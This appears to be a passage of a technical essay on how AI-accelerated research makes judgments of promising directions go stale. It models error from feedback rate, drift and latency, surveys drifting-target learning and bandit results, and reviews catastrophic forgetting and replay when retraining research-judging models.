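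Before AI, notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, according to an estimate in AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. At that rate, about one in 300 open problems would be solved in six months. Solving 32 out of 100 in that time corresponds to a half-life of about 11 months. The two lists differ, and the remaining problems are probably harder, so this rate isn't a reliable forecast. But even if the comparison is far off, mathematicians would still be learning whether conjectures are true much faster than before.

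Individual attempts are faster still. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI released work on 372 open problems on 6 October, using about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result. They say 42% of the results came with complete proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Even with a Lean proof, people still have to do a short check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

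It takes longer to find out whether a result opens a productive line of work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas once they understood them. He allows that AI models might understand them instead, which could also shorten this wait. But even the quick follow-up to the 3SUM refutation took longer than the few weeks in which several related hypotheses failed.

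Fast solutions can also prevent some slow outcomes from happening. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that a mere rumour about a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has fully developed. Researchers may respond by keeping promising directions secret. In both cases, others don't get to see where the direction would have led.

### How well early signs stand in for slow outcomes

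When an outcome takes too long to observe, researchers can use an early sign that usually goes with it. A common choice is citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations soon after publication. A training trick that other teams adopt at once can score well on a count over the first 15 months, but such a count is less suited to a result that others must understand before they can use it. Wang and colleagues found that papers with the same number of citations after two years later had very different totals, so citation velocity is a weak predictor of lasting influence.

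Adjusting for age solves only part of this problem. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* labels more than 100,000 computer science papers by their citations relative to other papers from the same year, then uses the labels to train a model that proposes research ideas. The trained model's ideas had higher estimated impact than the untrained model's. That estimate comes from comparing the new ideas with historical ideas for the same research goal, so it shows that the model learned what used to earn citations but can't show whether its ideas would pay off now.

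Small training runs are better evidence because they test the method itself, but they miss gains that grow with scale. They can also mislead researchers who combine gains measured separately. In the study by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying the individual improvements gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. Running the same method at three or four sizes is more informative than one small run because it shows whether the benefit grows.

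Expert ratings are the fastest substitute and the hardest to interpret. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) was publishing mathematicians' first impressions within three days of OpenAI's October release. Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". His comment shows how far the result was from what an expert thought possible, but that judgment was based on how research worked before AI sped up the field. Roman Sauer's reaction was more useful. He recognised that the solutions to two very different problems used his own technique, which replaces one kind of geometric space with another from a distant field. This is direct evidence that the technique works more widely than he knew, and other mathematicians can act on that evidence immediately.

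Language models can rate importance too. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having several models compare them in pairs, and it warns that the result is neither an expert consensus nor a forecast. One criterion is scholarly and historical fame, which helps identify problems that mathematicians have cared about. But fame acquired under earlier conditions is weak evidence of which solutions will lead to further results.

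### When an early sign stops working

For much of the history of mathematics, solving a famous hard problem was a good sign of importance. Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that a difficult proof used to settle most questions about direction and significance, though imperfectly, and that machine proofs that take little effort have broken this link. Difficulty had limited which problems people could solve and how much new theory they needed. Once a model can solve a hard problem in hours, solving it is weaker evidence of what will follow. Braverman concludes that mathematicians must now decide openly what they value. If he is right, more computing power won't settle that question, because the answer depends on people agreeing.

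Early citation counts can fall without any change in the quality of the work. The journal *Cell*'s impact factor, which counts citations in a paper's first two years or so, fell from 38.7 in 1998 to about 30 in the following decade. Wang and colleagues estimate that the lifetime citations of its papers rose by more than half over roughly the same period. The papers were collecting their citations later, and their impact time rose from 2.4 years to 4. Anyone who used the impact factor as an early sign would have concluded that *Cell* was publishing less influential work.

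AI could disturb citation velocity in a similar way. In Wang and colleagues' model, λ depends partly on how fast the whole literature grows, so a large increase in AI-written papers would change citation counts even if researchers valued the cited work the same. Small training runs can lose their value more gradually. If a laboratory keeps its tests the same size while its largest models grow 4.1-fold a year, the difference in scale between the tests and those models widens every year.

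Researchers can discover such a failure only by comparing the early sign with the slow outcome, so they still have to wait for the outcome. Suppose eight of the last ten methods that helped in small runs also helped at full scale, and the laboratory chose all ten at least three months ago. If the regime changed last month, the success rate may already have fallen to five in ten, but the first results that could show this are still two months away. If regimes last ten weeks, the record of eight in ten would typically come from an earlier regime.

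## Comparing the supply of feedback with the rate of change

Recent outcomes keep a judge up to date only if enough of them arrive before the field changes again. A short calculation shows how many outcomes are needed and what happens when AI speeds up some parts of research more than others.

### How far off a judge will be

Suppose a judge wants to know how often a certain kind of idea currently succeeds. It takes the success rate among the outcomes that arrived in the last W months. Four quantities determine the error in this estimate:

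- s, the noise in a single outcome. If ideas succeed with probability p and otherwise fail, s is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is at most 0.5.
- f, the feedback rate, in outcomes per month.
- v, the drift, meaning how much the true success rate changes per month. (In the earlier half-life formula, v counted results.)
- L, the outcome latency, in months.

The estimate is noisy because it rests on a limited number of outcomes. W months supply fW of them, and the average of that many independent outcomes has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{fW}$. The estimate is also stale. Outcomes in the window arrived W/2 months ago on average, and the true rate has moved by vW/2 since then. Finally, even an outcome that arrived today comes from a choice made L months ago, which adds vL. The total error is roughly

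$$E(W) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{fW}} + \frac{vW}{2} + vL.$$

A longer window reduces noise but makes the estimate staler, and it has no effect on latency. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives $s/\sqrt{fW} = vW$, so the best window is

$$W^* = \left(\frac{s}{v\sqrt{f}}\right)^{2/3}.$$

With this window the noise equals vW\* and the staleness is half of that. Together they come to

$$1.5\,vW^* = 1.5\left(\frac{s^2 v}{f}\right)^{1/3},$$

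and the total error is $v(1.5W^* + L)$.

Suppose s = 0.5, 100 outcomes arrive each month, drift is 0.01 (one percentage point) a month and latency is six months. The best window is then about 2.9 months, or about 290 outcomes. Noise and staleness together come to 4.4 percentage points, and latency adds 6 more.

Adding the errors from noise and staleness slightly overstates the total, because they sometimes cancel. If we instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, the best window is 3.7 months and the combined error is 3.2 points. This error still depends on s, v and f in the same way.

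### What happens when research speeds up

The table shows what happens when drift becomes ten times faster, with and without matching changes in feedback and latency. Errors are in percentage points.

| Change from the example | Best window | Noise and staleness | Latency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 months | 4.4 | 6 | 10.4 |
| Drift ×10 | 0.63 months | 9.4 | 60 | 69 |
| Drift ×10, feedback ×10 | 0.29 months | 4.4 | 60 | 64 |
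| Drift ×10, latency ÷10 | 0.63 months | 9.4 | 6 | 15.4 |
| Drift ×10, feedback ×10, latency ÷10 | 0.29 months | 4.4 | 6 | 10.4 |

If everything speeds up by the same factor, the error doesn't change. With a tenfold speedup, the window is ten times shorter but contains the same 290 outcomes. Faster progress alone therefore doesn't make a judge worse, and the worry about expiring heuristics applies only if outcomes speed up less than the field does.

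Noise and staleness depend on f and v only through the feedback-to-drift ratio, f/v. In the example, 100 outcomes arrive for every percentage point of drift. The error varies with the inverse cube root of this ratio, so it rises proportionally less than the number of outcomes falls. With ten outcomes a month instead of 100, the error from noise and staleness roughly doubles, to 9.4 points. Likewise, halving the error takes eight times as many outcomes.

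Latency is much more damaging, because its error grows in direct proportion to drift. The 60 points in the table mean that a laboratory can learn almost nothing about current conditions from the outcomes. We shouldn't take the figure literally, because a success rate can't rise by ten points a month for more than ten months, and a judge that always guessed 50% could never be off by more than 50 points. Extra feedback barely helps, as the third row shows. Latency becomes the larger source of error once L exceeds 1.5 times the best window, which in the example is 4.4 months. Beyond that point, a laboratory gains more from getting each outcome sooner than from running more slow experiments in parallel.

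A judge could try to correct for latency by extrapolating the fitted trend to the present. With three months of data, this would make the estimate worse, because the projection would have a standard error of about 26 points, far more than the drift it is meant to remove. With two years of data, the standard error falls to about 3 points, but the projection is reliable only if the trend has held steady for two and a half years.

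Choosing a direction depends on how success rates compare. If every kind of idea becomes less successful at the same pace, the judge's estimates will all be too high, but its ranking will still be right. But if the rates change at different paces, an error of ten percentage points can make a 10% chance of success look the same as a 20% chance.

### Proved results on drifting targets

Computer scientists have studied this problem since the early 1990s. In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1994) ask how long a learner can go between observations before losing track of a changing world. Their learner repeatedly gets a random case, predicts whether the answer is yes or no, and then learns the right answer. Between cases, the rule that determines the answers changes, but each version disagrees with the one before on at most a share Δ of cases. Since Δ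 is drift per outcome, it corresponds to v/f.

The learner knows which set of rules the true one comes from. The size of that set is measured by its VC dimension, d, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination. The learner keeps only recent examples and predicts with the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on them. Helmbold and Long proved that its error stays below ε if the drift, Δ, is less than about ε²/d, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For two common families of rules, no algorithm can tolerate much more drift than that. The error is therefore about √(dΔ).

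This is a square root instead of the cube root in the model above because Helmbold and Long assume that the answers are noise-free and that some rule in the set always fits exactly. A single counterexample then rules out a wrong rule, so the error after m examples falls as d/m instead of √(d/m). Balancing d/m against a staleness of mΔ gives √(dΔ). They also report that when no rule fits exactly, the algorithm tolerates drift of only about ε³/d, which again gives a cube root.

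Later work relaxed other assumptions:

| Source | Noise in outcomes | Pattern of change | Learner needs to know the drift? | Error under steady drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmbold and Long | None in the main result | Gradual | Only an upper limit | About √(dΔ) |
| Hanneke and colleagues | None | Any, including jumps | No | About √(dΔ) |
| Mazzetto and Upfal | Allowed | Any | No | About (dΔ)^(1/3) |

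Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, let the learner choose its window from the data by going back as far as some rule still fits with few mistakes. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, do this for noisy data. Their algorithm compares the most recent r outcomes with the most recent 2r. If the two samples differ by no more than noise would explain, it doubles the window and compares again. Otherwise it stops. Its error is within a constant factor of the best window's error, and no algorithm can do better than the cube root in the worst case. The constants in the proof are around 20, so the theorem gives the rate at which the error grows but not its size in a particular laboratory.

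The cube root is a better guide for research than the square root. A computer-checked proof is a nearly noise-free outcome, but the square root also requires a rule that predicts exactly which ideas will succeed, and nobody's research taste is that accurate. The error also depends on the factor d. If a judge has to learn about ten unrelated kinds of idea from the same 100 outcomes a month, each kind gets ten outcomes, and the error from noise and staleness rises from 4.4 points to 9.4.

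Recent work finds the same dependence in other settings. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) proves an error proportional to the cube root of Δ for rules that separate cases with a flat boundary, when some labels are wrong. *Operational Regimes in Non-Convex Optimization* (2026) simulated a sliding window on a noisy, steadily moving target. The window's predictions began to fail at a drift rate within 20% of the one given by a cube-root formula.

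Helmbold and Long wondered whether gradually reducing the weight of older examples would work much better than a fixed window. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, show that the best weights still come from balancing noise against drift. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2026) adds that if staleness is squared, as in the usual analysis of squared errors, the learner can use older examples when drift is slow, and its error falls faster.

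Mazzetto and Upfal also show that month-to-month change can exaggerate drift. In one of their examples, the true rule alternates between two versions, so it changes at every step but never moves far from its current version. All of the old data therefore stay useful. Similarly, if researchers drop an approach and return to it every few years, old outcomes may be more informative than the pace of change suggests.

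All three results in the table assume that the learner sees each outcome before its next prediction, so they contain nothing like vL.

### Sudden breaks

Real fields don't always drift steadily, as the failed hardness assumptions in complexity theory show. Suppose a success rate stays constant for two years and then drops by 24 points, which averages one point a month, as in the example. For six months after the drop, the judge's estimate is 24 points too high because every outcome it receives comes from a choice made before the drop. As new outcomes fill the window, this error shrinks to zero over the next 2.9 months. Only noise of about 3 points remains for the last 15 months of the new two-year period.

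The error averages 10.4 points over the two years, the same as under steady drift. In general, breaks of size J every R months have the same average effect as a drift of J/R per month, if the judge has time to recover between them. The formula therefore still gives the correct average error, but the average doesn't show that there is a long period when the judge is badly wrong and cannot tell from outcomes.

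Experiments on data streams show the same blind period. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) reports that delaying labels by 10,000 examples postponed the detection of a change by about the same number. *DT-GOL* (2026) calls this interval a "blind adaptation zone". In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023), classifiers of yearbook portraits lost accuracy when men's appearance changed sharply. Longer label delays slowed their recovery and, up to a moderate delay, increased the loss.

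If breaks come as often as outcomes, the judge never recovers. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, point out that learning is then impossible, since every observation is obsolete when it arrives. They propose using an early signal. On a website that recommends books, for example, data on whether a user downloads a book is available at once, but data on whether the user reads it arrives much later. Which books people download changes over time, but Vernade and colleagues assume that the chance of someone reading a downloaded book doesn't. Their algorithm therefore estimates download rates from recent data and the chance of reading a downloaded book from the whole history.

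A laboratory could treat small training runs the same way. Suppose drift is ten points a month, small runs finish within a week, full-scale outcomes take six months, and the link between small-run and full-scale success drifts by only one point a month. Latency then contributes about 2.5 points through the small runs and 6 through the link, compared with 60 if the laboratory relied on full-scale outcomes alone. The remedy also works only if the signal captures everything about an idea that affects the final result. Small runs miss benefits that grow with scale, as those of Transformers did.

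### Directions that nobody tries

The model assumes that outcomes keep arriving for the kind of idea being judged, but few arrive for directions that the judge rejects. If a rejected direction yields one outcome a month and the other numbers stay as in the example, the best window is almost 14 months and the error is 20 points before accounting for latency.

Mathematicians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler repeatedly picks one of K machines and sees only what that machine pays. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the average payouts change by a total of V over T rounds. They proved that in the worst case any strategy falls short of always picking the best machine by at least a constant times

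$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

Dividing by T gives a loss per round proportional to $(KV/T)^{1/3}$. V/T is the drift per outcome, so the loss again grows as the cube root of the drift, now multiplied by the number of options. Keeping track of ten directions is as hard as keeping track of two that change five times as fast. In the worst case, a randomly chosen machine is slightly better than the rest for a short period, and a new one is drawn before the gambler can identify it. A fixed number of sudden changes is easier to handle over a long enough time, because old outcomes stay valid between changes. Besbes and colleagues cite earlier results in which the total shortfall then grows only as √T.

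Cleaner experiments don't remove the problem. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) considers payouts with no noise, where one look reveals an option's current value. An inferior option can still become the best one while the current favourite's results stay the same. The gambler therefore has to keep checking the other options, and when the total change is large, the loss per round is proportional to $\sqrt{KV/T}$. This is a reason for a laboratory to spend part of its budget on directions that its judge rejects, even if the judge has been right about them so far.

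### Outcomes from many similar agents

The noise term also assumes that outcomes are independent. If n outcomes have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they contain only as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this correction to Kish (1965). However large n becomes, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

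Even a small correlation between outcomes can greatly increase the error. Suppose the 100 outcomes from each month have a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because the agents share a codebase and a base model, while different months are independent. The 100 outcomes are then worth only about 17 independent ones, and the error from noise and staleness rises from 4.4 points to 8.0. If drift becomes ten times faster and the laboratory responds by running ten times as many agents at once, its 1,000 monthly outcomes are worth only about 20 independent ones, and the error rises to 16 points. The error would have stayed at 8.0 if the laboratory had instead completed independent batches of 100 ten times as often. Whether uniform acceleration leaves the error unchanged therefore depends on where the extra feedback comes from.

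Nobody seems to have measured ρ for research outcomes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 among one model's repeated answers to the same question. At correlations that high, a hundred answers provide less information than two independent ones. But research projects differ from each other more than repeated answers to one question do.

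There is better evidence that AI systems propose similar research. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas with five agent systems and five language models. Within a research area, the ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers, as measured by the distance between their texts. Using models from several companies reduces the similarity only a little. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), materials science hypotheses from different providers' models had a similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated outputs of one model. But similar ideas can still succeed or fail independently, so these figures can't be used as estimates of ρ.

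Assigning agents different research directions can keep their work varied. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran teams of nine Claude agents on an AI alignment problem. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. Agents that started from different directions stayed more varied, improved faster and finished with better results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a newer Claude model and found no relation between the variety of the agents' ideas and their progress. These results concern finding one good method, though. A judge needs outcomes from many directions to learn which ones succeed, even if the best method comes from a narrow search.

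Correlation can also enter through grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows that when agents read the same evidence, the variance of their combined estimate never falls below σ² + γν², however many agents there are. Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the evidence, ν² is the variance of each agent's reading error, and γ is the correlation between those errors. If all the graders use the same model and it overrates a certain kind of result, adding graders won't reveal the error.

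### Estimating the quantities in a real laboratory

A laboratory should first fix what counts as success, since f, v and L can differ enormously between kinds of outcome. In the alignment experiments by Chen and colleagues, five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and produced roughly 150 scored methods. That is about three outcomes an hour, each taking an agent about an hour and a half. These scores come from small models. Chen and colleagues also tested one selected method for each of ten problems on a larger model, which gives ten slower outcomes. Outcomes from production systems are scarcer still. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report trying one of their agents' best methods on Anthropic's production training setup, where the improvement was within the noise. A judge that learned only from the small-model scores would have a very high feedback rate, but for a question the laboratory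 cares less about.

To estimate its feedback rate, the laboratory has to correct its count of outcomes for correlation. It can do this by comparing separate batches begun at about the same time. If the success rate is 30% and outcomes are independent, the success rates of batches of 100 should have a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation is 10 points, the variance is 4.8 times what it would be with independent outcomes, so each batch counts as about 21 independent outcomes. The count should also leave out scores selected for being high. Chen and colleagues warn that the best of 150 noisy scores is biased upwards.

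Latency includes the time a project spends in a queue. Averaging only finished projects underestimates it, because the slowest projects are still running. The Kaplan–Meier method described earlier can include these unfinished projects. Failed projects may also end sooner than successful ones, so the newest outcomes could make a direction look worse than it is. Grouping projects by the month they began, and comparing the groups only after nearly all of their projects have finished, avoids this bias.

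**Drift** is the hardest to estimate. In the example, drift would make two neighbouring three-month samples of 300 outcomes differ by three points, but the standard error of that difference is about four points. Samples a year apart would differ by 12 points, which is detectable, but by then the estimate describes the past year's drift. Laboratories can instead use the window-doubling method of Mazzetto and Upfal, which never estimates drift directly, or they can take a random sample of ideas they first tested a year ago and retest them on the current model. Because the ideas are the same, a change in how many help can't come from a change in what people propose.

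Since v will remain uncertain, it helps to calculate the error for several values. Doubling the drift in the example from one point a month to two raises the total error from 10.4 points to 17.5, and latency accounts for six of the about seven extra points.

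## Retraining a research model without losing what it knew

New outcomes can improve a model's judgment only if developers supply them to the model. Developers can do this in several ways, of which the cheapest is adding the outcomes to the prompt and the most expensive is a new pretraining run. Every method except adding to the prompt changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and can therefore damage abilities it already had.

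### Five ways to update a model

| Option | What it updates | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put new results in the prompt or a searchable store | Only what the model reads | Extra text with every question, and upkeep of the store | The search misses a relevant result, and the model gives its old advice |
| Fine-tune on new outcomes | The weights, to fit the new outcomes | One training run | Scores on older tasks and periods fall |
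| Fine-tune while replaying old data | The weights, to fit new and old examples together | A longer run, and a supply of old examples | The model learns new outcomes slowly or keeps giving expired advice |
| Refresh the base model on recent literature | General knowledge of the field | Billions of tokens of extra pretraining, then another round of judge training | Knowledge of older periods fades, or later training achieves less |
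| Retrain from scratch | Everything | Full pretraining and judge training | The field has moved on by the time the model is ready |

Putting individual findings in a model's prompt works well. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-4B about invented facts, such as a metal that melts when it gets cold. Under lenient marking, the model answered 4% of the questions correctly without the relevant fact and 91% with the fact in its prompt. None of the training methods they tried came close to 91% after a series of updates.

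In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a model that had to pick the right software tool for a request succeeded 42% of the time on its own and 100% of the time with a demonstration in its prompt. But each demonstration was an expert's answer to the same request. A store of past research can't contain such an answer for a new idea, because nobody knows the outcome yet.

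Research taste is also harder to fit into a prompt than a fact is. Scientific Judge, the citation-trained judge described earlier, learned from 720,341 pairs of papers, whereas a search tool returns a handful of results. A model can learn from those results that a method recently failed, but they are poor evidence of how often similar methods fail. Developers usually have to train the model on many outcomes to teach it those failure rates.

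### How new training overwrites old knowledge

Catastrophic forgetting happens because the same weights contribute to many predictions. Training on new data adjusts those weights to reduce the error on that data, without measuring how the changes affect older predictions.

Suppose, for example, that a judge uses two weights to predict how many points an idea will add to a benchmark score. It adds $w_1$ if the idea uses a larger model and $w_2$ if it uses more data. Past projects did both and gained 10 points, and the judge has settled on $w_1 = w_2 = 5$. A new project then uses only a larger model and also gains 10 points. Training on this result raises $w_1$ to 10 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because the new project used no extra data. The judge now predicts 15 points for projects that do both, although the past ones gained only 10.

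The judge didn't have to forget anything, since $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0$ fit both results. Training on the old and new projects together would have found those values. If the judge had only one weight for all projects, no value could fit both old and new results when they conflicted.

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in small networks. A network that had learned to add one to other digits lost the ability as it learned to add two. The best-known remedy of the deep learning era is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

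$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new data, $F_i$ estimates how strongly weight $i$ affects the old predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, a penalty as strong as the pull of the new data would stop $w_1$ halfway, at 7.5. The judge would then predict 7.5 points for the new project and 12.5 for the old ones, so both predictions would be off by 2.5. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it can't account for how lowering $w_2$ would offset a higher $w_1$.

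*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) sorts the remedies for forgetting into three groups. Developers can replay earlier examples, penalise changes to important weights, or add capacity to the network for each new task.

### Fine-tuning that forgets less

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, with supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates supplied answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. With either method, the balance between new skill and old depends on the training settings, so they trained dozens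 of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs. At the same level of new skill, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the old ability. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of old ability.

They explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers. If $\pi_0(y|x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the trained model's, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

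$$D = \sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)},$$

averaged over questions from the new task. Most tasks have many acceptable answers. Reinforcement learning makes the acceptable answers that the model already gives more likely, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Supplied answers can pull the model towards a distant solution that is no better.

To test this explanation, they built a toy task in which a small network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity. In this task, this KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights changed accounted for 34–58%. When they chose labels that minimized the divergence, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning isn't special in itself. In the language models, the divergence accounted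 for 71% of the variation, and nobody has shown that the relationship holds for the largest models.

Self-distillation aims to get the same benefit when a developer has only example answers. The same model acts as teacher and student, but only the teacher has an expert's answer in its prompt. The student writes a response, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. In the tool-use task, the teacher's answers diverged from the original model's about half as much as those of a model trained directly on the expert answers (0.68 compared with 1.26). Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also taught one model three skills in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while it learned the next, whereas with supervised fine-tuning its performance on each skill dropped once training on the next began.

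O'Neill and colleagues tested a longer sequence than three skills. They trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another, and then tested it on the first nineteen with strict marking.

| How they taught every fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement, repeated | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's responses | 13% |
| Distillation on the model's own responses | 27–31% |
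| Supervised training on 24 varied examples | 46% |

Learning from its own responses helped the model here too, as *RL's Razor* would predict, but varied supervised examples helped more. They changed the weights less than repeating one sentence did, which may explain part of their advantage. The facts were meant to contradict what the model knew, which makes them harder to learn than most research results.

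Retention depends most on how developers teach the later lessons. In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught one fact and then ten others. Switching the ten later facts from repeated statements to varied examples raised retention of the original fact by 37.6 percentage points. Making the same switch for the original fact had no clear effect. A developer therefore can't protect a heuristic by teaching it thoroughly once, because each later update puts it at risk again.

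When the model could no longer use a fact after repeated-statement training, 69% of its wrong answers contained something from a fact it had learned later. A research judge that failed in the same way would apply its latest lesson to unrelated ideas. Its answers might look up to date, and tests on recent ideas alone would miss the problem.

### What one round cost for Scientific Judge

Scientific Judge is a useful example of the cost of retraining because Tong and colleagues trained it at several sizes and checked what each model had lost. They used 32 to 128 graphics processors (GPUs) equivalent to Nvidia's H200, depending on the model's size. Training made one pass through the pairs, with eight attempts at each, for a total of nearly 5.8 million written-out judgments. They don't report how long this took. A day on 128 GPUs is 3,072 GPU-hours, which would cost about $9,200 at a hypothetical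 price of $3 per GPU-hour.

They then gave the models five tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and factual accuracy. The table compares each judge with its base model, in percentage points.

| Base model | GPUs | Average change | Largest fall | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 128 | −0.2 | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 128 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +1.5 |
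| Qwen2.5-14B | 128 | −0.4 | −2.3 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | −1.0 | −5.6 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64 | +0.8 | −1.7 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | −0.8 | −2.8 | +2.8 |

A judge can evidently learn from hundreds of thousands of outcomes with little damage to its general abilities. The largest fall, 5.6 points on a graduate-level science test, may be partly noise. The scores are consistent with a 198-question version of that test, on which 5.6 points is 11 answers. *RL's Razor* would also predict small changes, because Tong and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model.

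But this was one round of training, and keeping a judge current would take many. If each round took 0.2 points off the 30B model's average, twenty rounds would take off about four points. The loss could be much larger. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, twenty updates with varied examples lowered a general test score from 81.0% to 62.3%, even though each update taught only one fact. The updates also made it less effective to put new facts in the prompt, which needs no retraining. The model's accuracy at using those facts fell from 83.3% to 73.9%.

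A developer who has kept the old pairs can avoid a long chain of updates by retraining the original base model on old and new pairs together each time, so that every judge is only one round of training from its base. Each update then requires a full training run, which gets longer as the pairs accumulate.

### Replaying old examples

Replay adds a second goal to training:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}.$$

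The replay term can be the model's ordinary prediction error on old examples. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) got better results by instead penalising changes in the model's predictions on those examples, again measured by KL divergence.

Developers often don't have the data used to train a base model, but a language model can generate a substitute. When Marek and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model only the marker that opens a text, it produced passages resembling its pretraining data, such as a medical abstract and the start of a computer program. They then trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on the self-generated passages almost entirely prevented losses on three general tests. The penalty worked equally well with text from another developer's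 training data. When they instead trained the model to predict that other text, it forgot more than when trained on Verilog alone, perhaps because it had two new kinds of data to learn.

Replay can also shorten training. Small steps reduce forgetting, but the model needs more of them. With replay, Marek and colleagues could take large steps with little forgetting. They also tested LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the originals fixed. In their experiment with mathematical text, it learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning.

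Replay cannot add capacity to a model that is already full. Language models can store roughly 2–4 bits of information per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters holds at most about 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues trained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens, mostly in English. Even with replay, it could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size with much less pretraining improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. Small judges built on heavily trained base models are the most likely to have this problem, and they are also the cheapest to run.

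### Refreshing the base model

Newer base models seemed to help Scientific Judge with recent papers, so a developer may want to update the base model's general knowledge as well. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested ways to do this using 114 collections of web pages gathered between May 2013 and July 2024. They pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on the first collection, then updated them on each later one in order. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, each on all the pages collected up to a cutoff date, with the cutoffs about two years apart.

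The best updating method used old pages for half of each update, a technique called replay, and gradually reduced the size of its training steps. It used 440 billion tokens over the whole decade, while the seven fresh models used 1.16 trillion, or 2.6 times as many. It nearly matched them on web pages from earlier months and did better on pages from the current month. Without replay, the models forgot a lot. Replay reduced the error on older months by about 90%, while elastic weight consolidation reduced it by about a third.

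The saving depends on how often a developer needs a current model. The last of the seven fresh models used about 220 billion tokens, half as many as the whole chain of updates, and scored slightly higher on 22 general tasks (50.6 against 49.3). Starting fresh therefore makes more sense for a developer who needs only one model in 2024 and has nothing to build on, while one who already has last month's model can add another month with about 3 billion tokens. The comparison leaves out the judge training that has to follow each refresh, which could cost more than the refresh.

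### When a model stops learning well

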